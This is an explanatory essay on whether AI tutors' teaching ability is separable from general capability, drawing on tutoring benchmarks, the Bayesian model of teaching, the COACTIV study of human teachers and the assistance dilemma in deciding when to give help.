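# Whether Teaching Ability in Frontier AI Models Is Separable from General Capability

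## What the question asks and why it matters

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. People call the most capable ones frontier models, and many students now use models of this kind as tutors. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that systems like Khan Academy's Khanmigo reach millions of users. The models have become very good at solving the problems students bring them. Researchers disagree about whether skill at helping people learn comes with this problem-solving ability or whether developers have to build it separately.

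Suppose a student writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 by adding the numerators and the denominators. One tutor replies that the common denominator is 6, so the sum is 3/6 + 2/6 = 5/6. Another asks whether 2/5 is more or less than 1/2. It is less, which gives the student a reason to doubt the method, because adding 1/3 to 1/2 should give more than 1/2. Both replies draw on the same mathematics, but the first corrects this exercise, while the second is meant to help the student avoid writing 1/4 + 1/5 = 2/9 tomorrow, when no tutor is there to help.

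Teaching ability here means how much a model's help improves what a learner can later do without it. It depends heavily on the tutoring policy, which is the explicit or learned rule a tutor uses to decide what help to give next and when to withhold the answer. Few researchers have measured teaching ability directly. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded, 10 measured learning in human students, and one of those tested delayed retention or transfer to new material. Most of the other 78 judged the quality of the tutor's replies.

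### How developers make a model, and what an agent is

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science of general-purpose AI, divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, developers give the model broad knowledge by training it on billions or trillions of examples of text, images and sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers may show it examples of the behaviour they want (supervised fine-tuning) or reward its good attempts at a task (reinforcement learning). The reward can be based on people's preferences between outputs or, for mathematics and code, on a check of whether the result is correct.

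That last kind of reward matters a lot for teaching. A computer can instantly confirm that 5/6 is right, but it has no comparable way to confirm that a child now understands fractions, because the evidence comes later and has to come from the child.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps with little human involvement. Developers build one by connecting a model to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer interface, and by writing software that lets it plan and act. Engineers call that software scaffolding, but in tutoring the word means temporary help, such as a hint or a sub-question, that leaves the learner to do the reasoning. Progress on agents need not be progress on tutors, because a tutor may fail even when it produces the right answer, which would count as success for an agent.

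### General capability as a single number

Developers and outside testers score models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks such as graduate science questions, competition mathematics or repairs to real software. A model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a typical rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means both rank the models in the same order. General capability means whatever these scores have in common.

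Epoch condenses it into one figure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model with capability $C$ on a benchmark with difficulty $D$ and slope $\alpha$ as

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

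When capability equals difficulty, the model should score 50%. The slope sets how fast the score rises from there. The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, for example, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a fairly steep slope, so a model at 140 on the index should score about 25% on it, a model at 145 about 48% and a model at 150 about 72%. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the observed scores, then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The numbers are meaningful only relative to each other. A highly specialised model can have a low number even if it is excellent in its own field.

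In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch found that a single statistical component accounted for about half of the variation in scores, and offered two explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on every task, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, there are many unrelated abilities, and models improve on all of them at once because developers invest in each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. A second, weaker component distinguished Anthropic's Claude models, which were strong on agent tasks and less strong on images and advanced mathematics, roughly in line with the company's priorities. Epoch took this as slight evidence for the contingent world.

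None of the twelve benchmarks with the most weight in the main component tests teaching, so the index doesn't show whether teaching is part of general capability or a separate skill that somebody has to pay to develop.

### Two rival answers

The by-product hypothesis holds that tutoring improves with every model generation because it requires only general reasoning. To give the second reply to the fraction error, the tutor must know that the sum is 5/6, work out which mistaken rule yields 2/5, and find a question whose answer contradicts that rule. These problems have better and worse solutions, and a model that solves hard problems ought to find the better ones. On this view, holding back the answer is just a matter of following an instruction. Early language models give the hypothesis some support, since they outperformed specialised programs on many language tasks after little more than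 training to predict web text.

The best evidence for it comes from human students. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) gave general-purpose models two light prompts and had them tutor students for one hour each on material for the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate study. Students with an AI tutor improved by about 6 percentage points more than students who watched unrelated videos. Their average gain was within 0.6 points of that of students with expert human tutors, close enough to pass the study's equivalence test. Northcutt and colleagues regard this as a possible lower bound and expect larger gains as models improve.

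The by-product view depends most on that expectation, but the comparison with human tutors does not test it. The AI average combines 13 tutors, including small open models, so it cannot show whether the stronger ones taught better. When the researchers in the same study counted six teaching behaviours in the transcripts, the AI tutors clustered by developer, with no overlap between clusters. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that shared training practices explain this. If they are right, a model that teaches well out of the box may do so because its developer trained it to, and not as a by-product of general capability.

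According to the distinct-objective hypothesis, models tend to give answers because developers reward answers during post-training. Adak and colleagues argue that a model that has learned to be correct will usually give the student the full solution, whereas a good tutor often asks a guiding question or points out the mistake. In its strongest form, the hypothesis predicts that getting better at solving problems can make a model a worse tutor, because it has more solutions to give away.

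*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) found something close to this. In its experiments, models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family tutored a student, simulated by another language model, on multi-step mathematics problems. The paper measured answer leakage, the share of conversations in which the tutor gave the solution away. Leakage generally rose with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size), from 29% at 7 billion to 42% at 14 billion and 61% at 72 billion, although the smallest model, at 3 billion, leaked in 35% of conversations.

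Other tests find a similar weakness. *MMTutorBench* (2025), which scores tutoring on mathematics problems with images, reports that most of its 12 models could read the image and solve the problem but often failed to control how much guidance they gave. All of them fell well short of human experts. In *Sherpa* (2026), training for teaching raised a model's average on four tests of tutoring replies from 52.5% to 79.2%, which suggests that ordinary training had not already supplied most of the skill. Someone who sees teaching ability as a by-product of general capability could still answer that these tests score only replies, that the models in the older tests are well behind today's, and that *MMTutorBench* found proprietary models ahead of open ones.

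### Three senses of separable

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "separable", which covers three claims.

Teaching is *separable across models* if general capability does not predict which models teach well. To test this, researchers can score many models as tutors, or better, measure what students learn from them, and compare the ranking with a general capability index. Epoch has proposed much the same test for telling the deep world from the contingent one. It would take an unusual benchmark that models have not trained on and check whether scores follow general capability. Models released years apart rank in the same order on almost any measure, so a sample that runs from very old to very new models will make teaching look less separable than it is.

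Teaching is *separable in training* if developers can improve it while the model's other abilities stay about the same. The test is to take one model, post-train it for teaching, and run the general benchmarks before and after. A useful companion test is to change only the model's instructions. This leaves the model itself unchanged, so any teaching skill the instructions bring out must have been there already.

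Teaching ability is *separable in use* if developers' advances in teaching people do not also help autonomous agents. To test this, researchers have to check whether the advances carry over, either by running the improved tutor on agent tasks or by applying the tutoring data and methods to an agent.

In the study by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, whether more capable models teach better depends on the measure. Larger Qwen models gave away the solution more often, but they also raised the simulated student's success rate more: by 11 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 39 for the 72-billion one. However, success right after the conversation is a poor measure of learning. After training with no penalty for giving away solutions, the 7-billion model raised the student's success rate by 36 points, nearly as much as the 72-billion model, but it gave away the solution in 90% of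 conversations.

In training, the result was much cleaner. With a strict penalty for poor teaching, the same small model's leakage fell from 29% to 5%, and its general scores barely moved:

| Version of the 7-billion model | MMLU (broad knowledge) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH500 (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training for teaching | 77.9% | 86.8% | 75.4% |
| After training by reward | 77.3% | 86.1% | 73.6% |
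| After training on example conversations | 79.3% | 79.5% | 66.0% |

The bottom row shows that training on examples made the model considerably worse at mathematics. Teaching ability was therefore separable under one training method but not under another, even though both started from the same model. *MathTutorBench* (2025), a benchmark of mathematics tutoring, similarly found that specialising in teaching reduced problem-solving ability among the tutoring models it compared.

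The table provides very little evidence about separability in use, because all three benchmarks consist of exam-style questions and none requires a model to complete a long task. Even if a tutor were no better as an agent, the methods used to train it could help agent developers. Tutor developers have to work out how to reward a whole conversation when success only shows at the end, and agent developers face the same difficulty. In this case, however, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues borrowed in the other direction, taking their training algorithm from work on mathematical reasoning. Teaching could therefore be separable from general capability in training but not in use.

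The reverse combination is also possible. Even if each new generation of models taught better than the last, so that teaching was not separable across models, a developer might still be able to improve any one model's teaching without side effects. Funders would then have a reason to support that work.

Some findings are weaker evidence of separability across models than they seem. In *From Solver to Tutor* (2026), a general-purpose Qwen model tutored better than a sibling that its developers had tuned for mathematics. In *CSTutorBench* (2026), which tests small models as programming tutors, two general Qwen models scored 78% and 79%, while their code-specialised sibling scored 52%. These results count against the idea that subject expertise makes a good tutor, but not against the by-product hypothesis, which concerns general capability, because a specialised model may well have less general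 capability.

### Why the answer matters

Northcutt and colleagues observe that frontier work has mainly made models more capable, although AI could also make people more capable. A funder who wants to shift that balance might pay for better tutors. This would be a form of differential development, which means speeding up some technologies relative to others because they are safer or more protective. The grant would mainly benefit people if teaching ability is separable in use. Otherwise it would also advance agents, and the funder would have to judge which gains more, though a grant that helps learners a lot and agents a little could still be worth making. Under the by-product hypothesis, the funder might also worry that the next general model would have brought the same improvement anyway, so that the grant only brought it forward by a few months.

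## What teaching needs besides subject knowledge

Suppose a pupil writes 52 − 38 = 26. A tutor has to know that the answer is 14, work out how the pupil got 26, choose what help to give, and word it so the pupil can follow. These four parts of teaching draw on general capability to different degrees, so the by-product hypothesis could be right about some of them and wrong about others.

### What general capability could supply

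Of the four parts of teaching, general capability supplies subject knowledge most completely. A model that solves competition problems can do school subtraction and can probably also explain why borrowing works. But once a model gets nearly everything right at the level it teaches, further progress in problem-solving adds little. If newer models keep getting better at tutoring school mathematics, most of the improvement has to come from the other three parts.

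Diagnosis is partly a reasoning problem. A pupil who answers 26 to 52 − 38 probably took the smaller digit from the larger in each column, since 8 − 2 = 6 and 5 − 3 = 2. A pupil who borrowed a ten but forgot to reduce the tens column would have written 24. But 26 might just be a slip, and the tutor can't rule that out by reasoning from one answer. The tutor needs to set another problem, and some problems are much more informative than others. For example, 71 − 46 would be a poor choice because both faulty rules give 35.

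Models that solve problems well have not always been good at diagnosing students' errors. In *MathTutorBench*, GPT-4o scored 0.90 out of 1 on solving problems but only 0.37 on finding the first wrong step in a student's solution. Many tutoring systems don't attempt an explicit diagnosis. Of the 88 studies coded in a survey by Adak and colleagues, 20 built a learner model, an estimate of what the particular learner knows and misunderstands, and 14 of those used it to decide what to do next. The survey also cites a test in which tutors adapted only weakly to students' errors, even where the errors should have changed the teaching.

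The tutor has to compare ways to help. It could state the answer, draw the tens and units, set an easier problem, or ask the pupil to check the result by adding 26 and 38, which gives 64, not 52. A capable model can list these options and make a reasonable guess about how a pupil would respond to each. It is much harder to know which one will leave this pupil better at subtraction next week.

Wording is closest to what language models already do well, although good wording still depends on the diagnosis. In *Can AI be a Teaching Partner?* (de Souza, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), six judges worked through beginners' C programming exercises with ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. The models behaved similarly when the judges asked for examples or for explanations and analogies. The opening instructions affected them more when they had to teach by Socratic questioning, which leads the student to the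 answer through a series of questions. A plausible reading is that explaining is easy for all three models, while questioning requires them to keep deciding what to withhold.

### The Bayesian teacher

Cognitive scientists have a precise account of how diagnosis and choice fit together. In Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, a teacher has an idea in mind and chooses examples to get it across. The learner has several hypotheses about what the idea might be and updates them by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. If $h$ is a hypothesis and $d$ is an example, the learner's belief in $h$ after seeing $d$ is

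$$P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

Here $P(h)$ is the learner's belief beforehand, and $P(d \mid h)$ is how likely the example would be if $h$ were true. The sum in the denominator runs over every hypothesis the learner is considering. The teacher then chooses examples according to

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto \left(P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)\right)^{\alpha}$$

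$\alpha$ sets how strongly the teacher favours the best examples. At $\alpha = 0$ the teacher picks at random among true examples, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit it always picks the best one. Shafto and colleagues use $\alpha = 1$, so the teacher picks each example with probability proportional to the belief in $h$ it would produce.

Suppose a teacher wants to convey the rule "even" by showing one number from 1 to 10. The learner thinks the rule is either "even" or "multiple of four", considers them equally likely, and assumes the teacher draws examples at random from the numbers that fit the true rule. If the teacher shows 2, 6 or 10, the learner can rule out "multiple of four". If the teacher shows 4 or 8, the learner reasons that the number had a 1 in 5 chance of being drawn under "even" but 1 in 2 under "multiple of four". The learner's probability for "even" therefore falls from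 0.5 to (1/5) / (1/5 + 1/2), or about 0.29.

The last column below shows what happens if the rival in the learner's mind is actually "above five":

| Example shown | Belief in "even" if the rival is "multiple of four" | Belief in "even" if the rival is "above five" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Average for a random even number | 0.71 | 0.70 |
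| Average for a choice among 2, 6 and 10 | 1 | 0.67 |

Picking even numbers at random gives the learner an average belief of 0.71. Choosing carefully gives 1 if the teacher's model of the learner is right, but 0.67 if it is wrong. In both cases, the careful teacher knows everything about even numbers and chooses perfectly given what it believes about the learner.

Shafto and colleagues recommend the softer rule because always choosing the best example is fragile when the teacher may be wrong about the learner. In this example, the softer rule gives up a lot for that protection. With $\alpha = 1$, the average belief is 0.89 when the teacher has the right rival in mind and 0.68 when the teacher has the wrong one. It would be better to show 2, which rules out both rivals, or to ask the learner whether 7 might fit the rule, since a learner considering "above five" would say that it might.

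In the full model, the learner also knows that the teacher is trying to help. The learner reasons that a helpful teacher of "even" would have avoided 4, so it treats 4 as stronger evidence for "multiple of four" than if 4 had been drawn at random. After the learner sees 4, one round of this reasoning lowers its belief in "even" from 0.29 to 0.14, and further rounds lower it towards zero. So a careless example from a trusted teacher can mislead more than the same example found by chance.

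People do teach roughly this way in simple settings. Shafto and colleagues asked 18 students to convey the position of a rectangle on a screen by marking two points, which the computer labelled as inside or outside it. After adjusting for area, 87% of the inside points were in the corners and 97% of the outside points were close to the edge, as the model predicts. Other students, who were told that a teacher had chosen the points, tended to draw rectangles with the inside points in the corners. But the experiment made diagnosis very easy, since everyone knew the answer was a rectangle.

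This suggests that once a language model has an accurate model of the learner, choosing an example may be mostly calculation, which general capability should improve. The language model still has to find out from the learner which hypotheses they hold, though it may be able to guess the common ones from its training data.

### What studies of human teachers found

Teacher trainers have long debated how much teachers need beyond knowledge of their subject. In the 1980s, the educational psychologist Lee Shulman introduced the debate's main concept, pedagogical content knowledge, which is knowledge of how to make a particular subject understandable to learners. He distinguished it from knowledge of the subject itself and from general knowledge of teaching. It includes the mistakes pupils tend to make with fractions and several ways to explain why dividing by a half doubles a number. In one case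 study from this tradition, a teacher called Ms. Daniels understood the division of fractions reasonably well but could not give her students a correct representation of it.

The German COACTIV study tested the idea on a large scale. Baumert, Kunter and colleagues (2010, *Teachers' Mathematical Knowledge, Cognitive Activation in the Classroom, and Student Progress*) followed 181 mathematics teachers and the 4,353 pupils in their 194 classes from the end of grade 9 to the end of grade 10. The teachers took two written tests. In the subject test, for example, they had to say whether 0.999… equals 1 and why. In the teaching test, they had to sketch a parallelogram to which pupils might fail to apply the area formula, and list as many ways as possible of explaining why (−1) × (−1) = 1.

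Scores on the two tests correlated at 0.79 after allowing for measurement error, so teachers who knew more mathematics usually also knew more about teaching it. Teaching knowledge predicted pupils' progress better than subject knowledge did, with standardised coefficients of 0.42 and 0.30 respectively after controls for pupils' earlier attainment, family background and type of school. Two otherwise similar classes in the same type of school, whose teachers differed by two standard deviations in teaching knowledge, would end the year about 0.33 standard deviations apart, close to the 0.35 that the average pupil gained over that year.

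The study also traces the difference to classroom practice. Teachers with more teaching knowledge set tasks that required more thought, and their pupils reported more individual support. Subject knowledge had practically no effect on either, though it did help teachers match their tasks to the grade 10 curriculum.

These results have limits. Baumert and colleagues put the two kinds of knowledge into separate statistical models, and because the two correlate at 0.79, it is hard to tell how much either would add to the other. Teachers were not assigned to classes at random, although German states allocate them centrally. A University of Michigan research group that tested elementary school teachers could not separate everyday mathematical knowledge from the specialised mathematics that teachers use, though it could distinguish skill at diagnosing pupils' thinking.

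The comparison between training routes is perhaps more useful for judging separability. Teachers trained for Germany's academic schools had taken about a third more mathematics than those trained for other schools. They were 1.26 standard deviations ahead in subject knowledge but only 0.43 ahead in teaching knowledge. Most teachers trained in the former East Germany matched the non-academic group in subject knowledge but were 0.60 standard deviations behind in teaching knowledge. So teachers with the same knowledge of mathematics could differ considerably in how well they understood teaching it. Subject knowledge still mattered a great deal, because science teachers who had never studied mathematics found even the teaching test practically unsolvable. Baumert and colleagues conclude that subject knowledge limits how far teaching knowledge can develop, but that teachers do not pick up teaching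 knowledge incidentally.

That last conclusion may not hold for language models, because their written knowledge about teaching could well be a by-product of general capability. Pre-training data probably includes textbooks, teachers' guides and many exchanges in which someone explains a student's mistake, so a model may learn from it much of what a German teacher had to learn on a course. De Souza and colleagues cite a benchmark built from Chilean teachers' exams on which the best model scored 87%.

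Teaching also requires using that knowledge. *Opening up the black box* (2022) describes models of teacher competence that separate what teachers know from their skill at perceiving what is happening in a classroom. Similarly, a language model might list common subtraction errors when asked but overlook one in the middle of a conversation. COACTIV gives good reason to expect the parts of teaching to be separable, but its correlation of 0.79 describes people who learned mathematics and teaching in the same degree courses, so it does not indicate how closely the two are related in language models.

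Subject expertise can also hinder teaching. People who know a subject well tend to misjudge what beginners find difficult, which is called the expert blind spot. Mitchell Nathan and Anthony Petrosino found in 2003 that trainee teachers with more advanced knowledge of mathematics were more likely to believe that pupils must master equations before they can solve word problems. In fact, many pupils could solve a word problem before they could solve the matching equation.

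Models show some sign of this. De Souza and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models usually answered beginners' programming questions correctly but tended to give overly complex explanations. The cause may be different, though. A human expert may have forgotten what it was like to be a beginner, but a model was never a beginner in that sense, and its training data includes a great deal of beginners' writing. It may over-explain simply because its developers rewarded thorough answers, and a line of instructions might then fix the problem. That line would help much less if the model misjudges what beginners find difficult.

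### When to help and when to hold back

The Bayesian teacher is judged by what the learner believes immediately after the lesson, so it has no reason to withhold an answer, though good tutors do so to improve what the pupil can do later. If the Bayesian teacher could say "the rule is even numbers", the learner's belief in that rule would go straight to 1, and no example could raise it further.

Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who study educational software, use the term "assistance dilemma" for the problem of when to give students help and when to withhold it. According to LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, students who get little help have to construct the knowledge themselves, but they may flounder, become frustrated and waste time. More help gives them information they would not have produced on their own, but they may engage less and form weaker memories.

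Some invented numbers show how the best choice depends on the learner. Suppose that completing a step alone is worth 1 unit of lasting learning, completing it after a hint is worth 0.8, reading the tutor's solution is worth 0.4, and getting stuck is worth nothing. The expected value of waiting is the pupil's chance of succeeding alone, and the expected value of a hint is 0.8 times the chance of succeeding with it:

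| Pupil | Chance alone | Chance after a hint | Value of no help | Value of a hint | Value of the full solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly there | 90% | 95% | **0.90** | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Partly there | 30% | 70% | 0.30 | **0.56** | 0.40 |
| Lost | 5% | 30% | 0.05 | 0.24 | **0.40** |

A tutor that always explains holds back some pupils, but others sometimes need to be given the answer. Instructing a tutor to ask guiding questions and never reveal the solution is therefore an incomplete policy, even though it avoids answer leakage.

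Estimating the chances in this table is diagnosis, and general capability could help with it, because a stronger model may infer more from the way a pupil sets out a problem. The values are facts about human learning, and small changes in them can reverse the decision. If reading a solution were worth 0.6 instead of 0.4, the tutor should show it to the second pupil as well. Researchers have not settled these values, so a model cannot simply look them up. *Generalizing the Assistance Formula*, by Pavlik and Koedinger, cites a 2008 paper whose title calls the dilemma a "fundamental unsolved problem".

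Researchers have made progress on parts of this problem by adapting help to each student. Pavlik and Koedinger cite software that schedules practice for the individual learner and software that gradually withdraws worked examples as the learner improves. They call for similar work on other choices, such as when to give feedback and whether to use concrete or abstract material. *Extending the Hint Factory for the Assistance Dilemma* (2020) presents a predictor, built from student data, of when a student using a propositional logic tutor needs a hint but has not asked for one. A chatbot that only answers requests leaves that judgement to the student, who may not realise they need help.

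All of this work relies on records of what students did after receiving help or going without it. A developer who trains a tutor by reward also has to decide how much to reward giving help relative to withholding it, and without such records that decision is largely a guess.

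## How a model's teaching is scored

Researchers have few records of how help affected real students, so they usually give an AI tutor an exam on teaching instead, ask people or another model to judge its replies, or have it teach a student simulated by another language model. These measures can disagree about which of two replies is better.

### Exams on teaching

One way to score a model's teaching is to give it an exam, as if it were a trainee teacher. The Pedagogy Benchmark by Lelièvre and colleagues uses multiple-choice questions from Chilean teachers' exams. A program compares the model's choices with the answer key and reports the percentage correct, so the test costs little to run and anyone can repeat it.

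*ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets 500 questions that are closer to classroom practice. Each describes a situation, such as a struggling pupil who needs help managing their emotions, and asks which response is best. The models tended to choose the same wrong option, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to a preference for pedagogical style over the goal stated in the question. But the shared errors could also mean that the answer key is debatable, and a percentage score doesn't show which explanation is right.

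An exam also tests only whether a model recognises good teaching, which is easier than doing it. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) tests both, using 923 dialogues about students with challenging behaviour, built from case studies in education and psychology. Models were better at choosing a suitable strategy from a list than at writing a reply that fitted the student, so a good exam score is weak evidence about how a model will handle a conversation.

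### A trained scorer for single replies

In *MathTutorBench*, the tested model is given a mathematics problem and a short conversation in which a student has made a mistake, and it writes the teacher's next reply. Some of the conversations come from Bridge, which has 700 excerpts from real online tutoring by novices, each with a reply that an expert has revised. The rest come from MathDial, which has about 2,900 conversations between human teachers and simulated students. A small scoring model compares the tested model's reply with the human teacher's, and the tested model's win rate is the share of cases in which its reply is rated higher.

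The researchers trained the scorer on better and worse replies, where "better" meant guiding the student with questions and hints instead of giving the answer. In a test, it distinguished expert teachers' replies from novices' with high accuracy. The scorer therefore probably detects how experts write, but nobody has shown that students learn more from the replies it scores higher.

Scoring a single reply may also reward the appearance of guidance more than its substance. A Llama model with only 3 billion parameters won 64% of its comparisons with human teachers, the joint best result under simple instructions. Yet in another task it reached the right answer only 13% of the time after a student had proposed a wrong one. A tutor who doesn't know the answer can still ask a sensible question but will struggle when the student replies and wants to know if they are right, and a scorer that sees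 only one reply will miss this.

*SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) found pedagogical failures in 17.7% of single replies and 77.8% of longer dialogues, averaged across 11 models. The student in the longer dialogues is written to push a little harder each time for the wrong kind of help. The results therefore show that a good first reply is a poor guide to what a tutor does under pressure, but the 77.8% is not the failure rate in ordinary lessons.

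Training data that resembles the test can also inflate scores. MathDial is public, and researchers have used it to train tutors. A tutor trained on it has practised imitating some of the teachers whose replies its own are compared with, so its score may rise even if it teaches other students no better. *MathTutorBench* also describes its problem-solving task as contaminated, meaning that models have probably seen the problems in training.

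### Expert rubrics and a model judge

A rubric replaces the overall verdict with a list of specific criteria. Scale AI's *TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,490 conversations on science, mathematics and computing at American high-school level. Subject experts wrote 15,220 criteria for them, between 3 and 39 per conversation. The experts first wrote an ideal reply to each conversation, according to an announcement of the benchmark. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, decides whether the tutor's reply meets each criterion.

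Critical criteria have a weight of 5 and others a weight of 1. A few have a weight of −5, for things a tutor should not do, such as revealing the answer when the task is to give a hint. If $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $r_i$ is 1 when the reply meets it and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

To see what this rewards, take an example from Hazra and colleagues. A student solving 3x + 5 = 20 asks whether x = 2. One tutor replies "No, x = 5" and writes out the full derivation. Another praises the student for trying a value and asks what 3x + 5 comes to when x is 2. The rubric below is invented, but follows the format of *TutorBench*:

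| Criterion | Weight | Full solution | Guiding question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the reply is mathematically correct | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gives the student a useful next step to do | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| States that 2 is not the solution | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains how to isolate x | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Encourages the student | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reveals that x = 5 | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| **Total out of 13** | | **2 (15%)** | **11 (85%)** |

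The guiding question scores much higher only because the task was to give a hint. *TutorBench* also has tasks in which the tutor must assess a student's work and explain the mistakes. Suppose that for such a task the experts gave a weight of 5 to stating that 2 is wrong and to explaining how to isolate x, reduced the weight of the next step to 1, and dropped the penalty. The full solution would then score 15 out of 17 (88%) and the guiding question 7 out of 17 (41%). Whoever writes the weights has to take a position on the assistance dilemma, and the score depends on that position.

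The invented rubric also gives 5 of its 13 points for correct mathematics, which any strong problem-solver will earn. The real criteria are similarly mixed, covering factual accuracy, tone, formatting and the ability to read images, as well as whether the reply suits the student's level. More than half of the conversations include a picture of the student's work, so a model that reads images poorly may lose points however well it teaches. *MMTutorBench* has a similar mix. It marks a tutor down for giving the whole solution, but also scores whether the reply finds the key insight and carries out the next operation correctly.

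The judge seems fairly reliable. Srinivasa and colleagues collected three human ratings for every criterion on a subset of 250 conversations. The judge's F1 score, which combines missed passes and false passes into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.81 against the majority of the humans. The median human expert scored lower. So the judge can apply the criteria, though they could still be the wrong ones.

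Jiang and colleagues note that model judges can favour longer answers, answers in a certain position and their own outputs. The last bias matters for *TutorBench* because a Claude model judges other Claude models, although narrow pass-or-fail questions probably allow less favouritism than an overall grade. For *ELBench*, Jiang and colleagues chose the judge that agreed best with human annotators from five candidates, and took a majority vote over nine runs, varying the order of presentation.

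Finally, Srinivasa and colleagues kept only conversations on which at least three of five chosen models scored below 50%. This keeps the test difficult, but a score of 55% is therefore a poor measure of how often a model teaches well in ordinary use. The filter may also put those five models at a disadvantage against models that were not used in the selection.

### Long student histories

Most benchmarks show the tutor a single problem, which makes it hard to test whether the tutor can develop an understanding of a student. LongTutor provides 1,000 cases, each with 199 records of a student's past work and a new question. *RegulaTutor* (2026), which tests a tutoring system on LongTutor, describes three separate scores. The first measures how well the tutor finds relevant evidence in the student's history. The second measures how often it correctly classifies the student's current knowledge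 into one of four categories. The third measures the teaching itself by averaging ratings from 1 to 5 for use of the history, choice of strategy, coherence and appropriateness.

Separate scores are useful because they can reveal a tutor that diagnoses well but gives every student the same explanation. The teaching score is still an opinion about a reply, so a tutor could probably raise its mark for using the student's history by mentioning an old mistake, whether or not this helps the student.

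### Simulated students

To get away from opinions, some researchers test the learner. Shi, Liang and Xu (2025), in *EducationQ*, used 1,498 hard multiple-choice questions from two general benchmarks. The simulated student, Llama 3.1 70B, first answers each question alone. The tutor sees the question, the student's reasoning and whether the answer was right, but not the list of options. After five rounds of conversation the student answers the same question again, and the tutor's score is

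$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}$$

A simulated version of the student who thought that x = 2 can copy "x = 5" from the full solution into the second test, so that reply has a gain of 1. After the guiding question, the student works out that 3 × 2 + 5 is 11 and knows that 2 is wrong, but still has to find the answer. If it does so 60% of the time, the expected gain is 0.6. The full solution therefore scores higher than the guiding question on this measure, even though it scored 15% on the hint rubric.

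Shi and colleagues hide the options and tell the tutor not to reveal answers, but the tutor can still reveal that the student's first answer was wrong. One part of the test, GPQA Diamond, consists of 198 difficult science questions with four options each, and the student initially gets 47% of them right. If it keeps its correct answers and, on learning that the others are wrong, guesses at random among the three remaining options, it would gain about 18 percentage points (53% × 1/3) without learning any science. The largest gain that Shi and colleagues report on these questions is 12.6 points. The conversations surely contained some useful teaching, but the gain doesn't measure how much.

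The tutors' rankings may depend less on the choice of simulated student than the size of the gains does. The default student is the same model as the top-ranked tutor, which could have given that tutor an unfair advantage. When Shi and colleagues tested three tutors with two other simulated students, the gains shrank but the tutors stayed in the same order.

*TeachBench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) reduces the leakage by never showing the tutor the test question. The tutor receives only the relevant topics from the syllabus, sometimes with example problems, and teaches for up to 30 turns. The student, a small Qwen model, answers questions from the Gaokao, China's university entrance exam, before and after the lesson. For example, the tutor might teach linear equations without knowing that the test will ask the student to solve 4x + 3 = 31, so telling the student the answer to some other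 equation would not help.

A harder problem is that the simulated student may already know the material. On the mathematics questions, Li and colleagues found that listing the relevant topics in the student's instructions raised its accuracy by 4.37 points. The best tutor raised it by 7.63 points, so more than half of that gain required no teaching. A list of topics rarely teaches a person anything, but it can prompt a model to use what it learned in training. When Li and colleagues instead counted a question as solved if any of up to 64 attempts succeeded, the tutors helped much less. Much of the teaching seems to have made the student more consistent on questions it could already sometimes solve.

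In both studies, the simulated student can also consult the conversation during the second test, like a pupil taking the tutor's notes into an exam. But teaching ability means what a learner can later do without help. Nothing in the simulated student changes during the lesson, so the gain would disappear if the researchers removed the conversation.

Adak and colleagues list other ways in which a simulated student can inflate its tutor's score. It may act confused and then recover unrealistically quickly, or it may come from the same model family as the judge and share its preferences. Teachers who have examined simulated students also say they are too attentive, so a tutor could score very well with long explanations that might bore a real student.

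### Educators' preferences

People can judge whole conversations without a fixed answer key. In *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025), Google's LearnLM team asked 189 educators to play learners in 49 scenarios. Each educator talked to two models in turn without knowing which was which. About three experts from a second group of 206 then reviewed each pair of conversations and said which tutor had taught better.

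The team converted these choices into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If two tutors have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the usual formula for the chance that an expert prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A tutor rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of their comparisons. The rating depends on which tutors and scenarios are in the arena, and on what experts believe good teaching looks like.

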